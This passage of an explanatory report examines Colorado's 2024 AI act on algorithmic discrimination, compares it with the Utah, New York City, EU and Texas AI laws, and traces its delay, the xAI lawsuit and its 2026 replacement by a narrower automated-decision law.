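Some states had also passed earlier laws, each covering a single use of AI. Before New York City began enforcing its law, Illinois and Maryland already required employers to tell job applicants about certain AI tools and get their consent, according to the National Law Review. The Illinois law, in force since 2020, applies to AI analysis of video interviews, while Maryland's applies only to facial recognition during interviews.

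Colorado itself had already enacted a law on algorithmic discrimination, SB 21-169, in 2021. It forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics, and it required the insurance commissioner to write rules for checking that they comply. The 2024 act largely left insurers to this earlier law. Given SB 21-169, the 2024 act could be the first only among comprehensive AI laws.

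### The European Union: a law about AI in general

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, applies stricter rules to AI that poses greater risks. The text adopted in 2024 has four main parts:

- Article 5 bans eight practices. They include social scoring, building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.
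- Article 6 and two annexes define high-risk AI systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. Others are systems for listed uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and border control, or justice and elections.
- Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic content.
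- Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose AI models. Their developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most powerful models, which the act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, also need safety evaluations and incident reporting.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer (the "provider" in EU terms) must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. Outside bodies carry out some assessments, mostly for regulated products and some biometric systems. For the other listed uses, including hiring, the developer assesses its own system.

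If the Denver company were in Dublin, its tool would be high-risk because the EU's list of high-risk uses includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Before selling the tool, the vendor would have to complete a self-assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. The employer would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants it was using the tool (Article 26). These duties don't apply yet because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules.

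Under the EU act, the rejected applicant could ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86), and could complain to a national authority. Colorado would have given her more in some ways, by requiring the company to give reasons without a request and by letting her correct her data and appeal. The EU act has neither of those last two rights, although EU data protection law lets people correct their data and ask for human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Colorado also required ordinary private employers to complete an impact assessment. The EU's equivalent, in Article 27, applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

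Colorado's act clearly resembles the EU's AI Act. Both attach the heaviest duties to systems that can do the most harm, and both divide those duties between the companies that build AI and the ones that use it. Colorado's exclusions for narrow procedural tasks and for tools that look for patterns in past decisions closely follow two exceptions in Article 6 of the EU act. But the EU's exceptions never apply to a listed high-risk system that profiles people, so they don't cover a tool that scores job applicants.

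Colorado's act left out more of the EU's AI Act than it included. It banned no practices, didn't require anyone to certify a system before it went on sale and, after the Senate's cuts, had no rules for general-purpose models. Its high-risk duties concerned only discrimination, while the EU's also cover health, safety and other fundamental rights. An AI system that misread X-rays equally badly for everyone could have violated the EU's accuracy requirement without causing algorithmic discrimination under Colorado's act. But Colorado's eight fields included ordinary housing decisions and legal services, which the EU's list mostly omits.

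The EU's penalties are also much heavier than Utah's or New York's. A company that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

The EU act doesn't affect whether Colorado was first among US states. Colorado's act was technically earlier, since Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, four days before the Council of the EU gave its final approval, although the European Parliament had passed the text in March. The comparison does weaken the claim that Colorado's act is comprehensive. By the EU's standard, it covers roughly one part of a comprehensive AI law, the part on high-risk systems, and addresses only one kind of harm.

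### The four laws side by side

| | Colorado's 2024 act | Utah's SB 149, as enacted | New York City's Local Law 144 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Eight fields of decision; AI disclosure in any sector | Consumer dealings and licensed occupations | Hiring and promotion | Nearly all, public and private |
| Risks | Discrimination | Deception about AI | Unequal selection by sex, race and ethnicity | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
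| Actors | Developers and deployers | Users of generative AI | Employers and employment agencies | Developers, deployers, importers and distributors |
| Testing | Deployer's yearly impact assessment | None | Independent yearly bias audit | Conformity assessment before sale |
| Enforcement | Attorney general alone | Division of Consumer Protection; up to $2,500 per violation | DCWP; up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily | National authorities and the European Commission; up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

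## Did the act ever apply, and what replaced it?

Nobody ever enforced Colorado's 2024 act, but its repeal was not yet in effect when its duties were due to start on June 30, 2026. Polis signed the replacement act on May 14, 2026, but the repeal it contains takes effect only on January 1, 2027, and nothing in the replacement act stopped the old duties from starting in the meantime. A court order kept the attorney general from enforcing them. Most accounts say that the state repealed the 2024 act before its duties applied, which is accurate about the practical result but not quite accurate about the legal timing.

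Polis signed SB 24-205 into law on May 17, 2024, but companies had until February 1, 2026 to comply with its main duties. The legislature later moved that deadline to June 30, 2026.

### How the start date moved

Senator Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, first tried to loosen it in spring 2025. His bill, SB 25-318, would have narrowed and postponed the act's duties, but a Senate committee killed it in early May at his request.

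The legislature tried again to amend the act in a special session that opened on August 21. Lawmakers filed four bills, but consumer advocates and a divided technology and business lobby could not agree on a compromise, according to LexBlog. On August 26 the legislature delayed the act instead. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the date from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026, which gave lawmakers one more regular session to reach an agreement.

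In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It criticized Colorado's act by name and suggested that the act could force AI models to produce false results. The order could not cancel a state law, but it told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

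The first challenge came on April 9, 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and maker of the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. xAI argued that the act would violate the First Amendment by making developers give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the act allowed some discrimination while forbidding the rest, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination left out uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

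The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It reasoned that deployers had to monitor their systems' results, that these results would inevitably differ between groups, and that fear of liability would lead deployers to adjust their systems by race or sex until the differences disappeared.

This argument has some force against the part of the act that seemed to cover disparate impact, which had also worried Polis. It is weaker against the act as a whole, which covered only unlawful treatment or impact and required reasonable care rather than equal results. Most of the act's duties also did not concern what a chatbot like Grok tells its users, unless someone used it to help make a decision about something such as a job or a loan.

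No court has weighed these arguments, because Weiser, whom Jenner & Block describe as already skeptical of the act, did not contest a pause. He and xAI filed a joint motion on the day the Justice Department intervened, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the federal government's version of it on April 27. The order bars Weiser from starting any investigation or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. It covers the 2024 act and any replacement the legislature passed that session. Chung did not find the act unconstitutional or likely to be so.

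Work on a replacement had already begun by then, so the lawsuit added pressure but did not start the rewrite. Polis had convened a working group in fall 2025, and the new bill reflected its recommendations, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The Colorado Broadcasters Association's *2026 Session Summary* (2026) reports that the group worked for six months.

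Lawmakers introduced SB 26-189 on May 1 and passed it in eleven days, by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, also sponsored this bill. He told CBS News that the 2024 act had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

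### The six-month gap

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and rewrites the part of the state's statutes that contains the 2024 act. Section 5 sets an effective date of January 1, 2027 for everything except a few provisions that took effect on signing, including instructions for the attorney general to write rules and a $46,190 appropriation to the state's law department. The repeal is not among those exceptions, so on a literal reading, Colorado companies have owed the 2024 act's duties, including impact assessments, since June 30, 2026.

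This may be a numbering mistake in a bill that the legislature passed in a hurry. The same list brings forward a clause about joining parties to a lawsuit, which has no obvious urgency, but omits the neighboring clause that gives the attorney general a general power to make rules. The General Assembly's web page for the bill gives May 14, 2026 as the effective date, without exceptions.

Lawyers have mostly treated the old act as gone. The law firm Morrison Foerster concluded in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) that it "will not take effect". *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's 2026 opinion piece for IAPP, calls it "never implemented", which is a safer description because it is true however one reads section 5.

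The gap has had little practical effect. Weiser, the act's sole enforcer, confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The April order also protects companies based on when a violation occurred, so Weiser cannot wait for the court's ruling and then pursue a company for skipping an impact assessment in July 2026.

Some reports missed the replacement. On June 8, 2026, 25 days after Polis signed the new law, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) said the United States was about to get "its first real artificial-intelligence enforcement deadline". The date was arguably correct, given section 5. The claim about enforcement was wrong, because the court had barred enforcement six weeks earlier and Utah had been able to fine businesses under its AI rules since 2024. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI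 Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) corrected such headlines and accurately described the old act as dead "in any practical sense".

In July, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

### What critics and supporters said

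Business critics mainly objected to the cost of the risk programs and yearly assessments, which the act required even without reason to suspect discrimination. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. Nobody can check that forecast because the act never applied.

Supporters could answer that the paperwork was meant to make employers look for discrimination. A rejected applicant can't see that a tool gives lower scores to older people in general, and the employer may not see it either unless the law requires a check. Critics fairly replied that ordinary discrimination law already gives employers a reason to check their tools. But that law usually depends on victims suspecting discrimination and finding evidence of it, and people rejected by software rarely do either.

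Organized labor did not line up neatly behind the act, since the state's AFL-CIO had opposed the 2024 bill.

The replacement act's sponsors kept the consumer side of the argument and gave up most of the rest. They argue in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people who lose a job or a home to automated technology deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes, without "onerous" demands on business. This answers the complaint about cost but not the worry about discrimination that no individual can see.

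### The Denver applicant under the replacement act

The replacement act regulates "automated decision-making technology", which it defines as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output for decisions about individuals. The definition does not mention AI. The act covers a system if it "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome.

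The Denver company's hiring tool would clearly qualify, because recruiters interview only people who score above 70. Suppose that in February 2027 the company rejects the 57-year-old woman who scored 58.

The vendor must still tell the company the tool's purpose, the categories of data used to train it and its known limitations. The vendor no longer has to explain how it tested for bias. The company doesn't need a risk management program, an impact assessment or a yearly review. Neither business has a duty under the act to take reasonable care against discrimination or to report it to the attorney general. The term "algorithmic discrimination" no longer appears in the statute.

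The applicant must still get notice that the company uses such a tool, though a prominent link near the online application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the company has to send her:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it
- instructions for finding out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights to correct data and to ask for human review

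The first item is weaker than the 2024 act's version, which required disclosure of the principal reasons for the decision. The new text requires only a description of the decision and of the tool's role in it. The attorney general's rules could narrow the difference.

She can correct facts, such as the employment gap the tool wrongly detected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores", so she can't dispute her score of 58. She can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives the company more room to refuse than the old test of technical feasibility did. Any review she gets should be better, though, because the reviewer must now have training and the authority to overturn the decision, look at primary evidence such as her résumé, and not simply defer to the score.

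The new act is stricter than the old one in a few other ways. It gives no relief to employers with fewer than fifty staff, and it covers insurers' hiring tools, which the old act apparently exempted. If an applicant sues for age discrimination under state law, a court must assign the company and the vendor each their share of the fault, as long as the company used the tool as the vendor intended. Contract terms that shift this liability between them are generally void.

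Only the attorney general can sue a company that breaks the act. Until 2030, an attorney general who thinks the problem can be fixed must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

Some lawyers still call Colorado's law comprehensive. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the replacement as a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for automated decisions, and Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* refers to its "comprehensive requirements" (and misdates the signing to May 20). The word is defensible, in the privacy-law sense, for a law on automated decisions, but the replacement is not a comprehensive law on AI. It still binds both developers and deployers in seven of the original eight fields, all but legal services. But it largely exempts health care providers and health insurers,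 except when they hire, and it drops the general duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. A separate Colorado law on chatbots, HB 26-1263, now covers part of that duty.

### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The attorney general must adopt rules on the notices, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the duties start. His office published a first draft on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the draft set out what employers should tell a rejected applicant, who is qualified to review a decision and which records to keep. A revised draft followed on October 6 and a public hearing on October 26.

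Both sides repeated their earlier complaints at this stage. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. It also objected to a draft rule that presumes material influence in some cases, and complained that the state had not estimated compliance costs. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in asking for stronger rules.

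Weiser's office had only assured businesses that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind anyone. The April court order is binding, and it also covers the replacement act. Under the order, xAI has until 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask for an injunction. (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave the deadline as June 11, counting from the signing of the new act, but the order counts from the adoption of the rules.) As of November 16, xAI had not filed a motion and the case was on hold. Unless the court acts very quickly or changes its order, the new duties will begin on January 1 with nobody able to enforce them.

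### Was Colorado first to apply?

If "first" means the first law to bind anyone, Colorado loses to Utah, whose disclosure rules applied from May 2024, and to Texas.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, has applied since January 1, 2026. An earlier Texas bill had followed Colorado's approach, with duties of care and impact assessments for high-risk systems, but the legislature passed a different kind of law. TRAIGA forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to:

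- incite people to harm themselves or others, or to commit crimes
- discriminate unlawfully against a protected class
- infringe constitutional rights, if that is the system's sole purpose
- produce child sexual abuse material or certain sexual deepfakes

Government agencies face additional rules, including a ban on social scoring and a duty to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give companies 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot fix.

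TRAIGA covers more kinds of harm than Colorado's 2024 act, so Texas has a decent claim to the first broad state AI law to apply. But TRAIGA requires much less of an ordinary company than Colorado's act did. It states that disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. If the Denver company were in Dallas, it could use its tool without testing it, telling applicants about it or giving them reasons, as long as it did not mean to exclude older people.

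| Law | Signed or approved | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's SB 149 | March 13, 2024 | May 1, 2024 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | May 17, 2024 | June 30, 2026 on paper; never enforced |
| EU AI Act | May 21, 2024 | February 2, 2025 (bans); December 2, 2027 (hiring and other listed high-risk uses) |
| TRAIGA | June 22, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado's replacement act | May 14, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

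In their July 2024 brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, Rice and colleagues suggested that Colorado's act might become the first comprehensive AI law in the world to take effect. At the time, Colorado's main duties were due to start in February 2026, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems six months later. The forecast made sense only for high-risk systems, because the EU's bans were due to apply in February 2025, a year before Colorado's act. The bans applied on schedule, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models followed that August.

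Both governments then postponed their high-risk rules. The EU's now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If neither government delays again, Colorado employers will have to give rejected applicants an explanation starting eleven months before the EU's hiring rules apply. The Colorado law requiring this is much weaker than the one Rice and colleagues had in mind.
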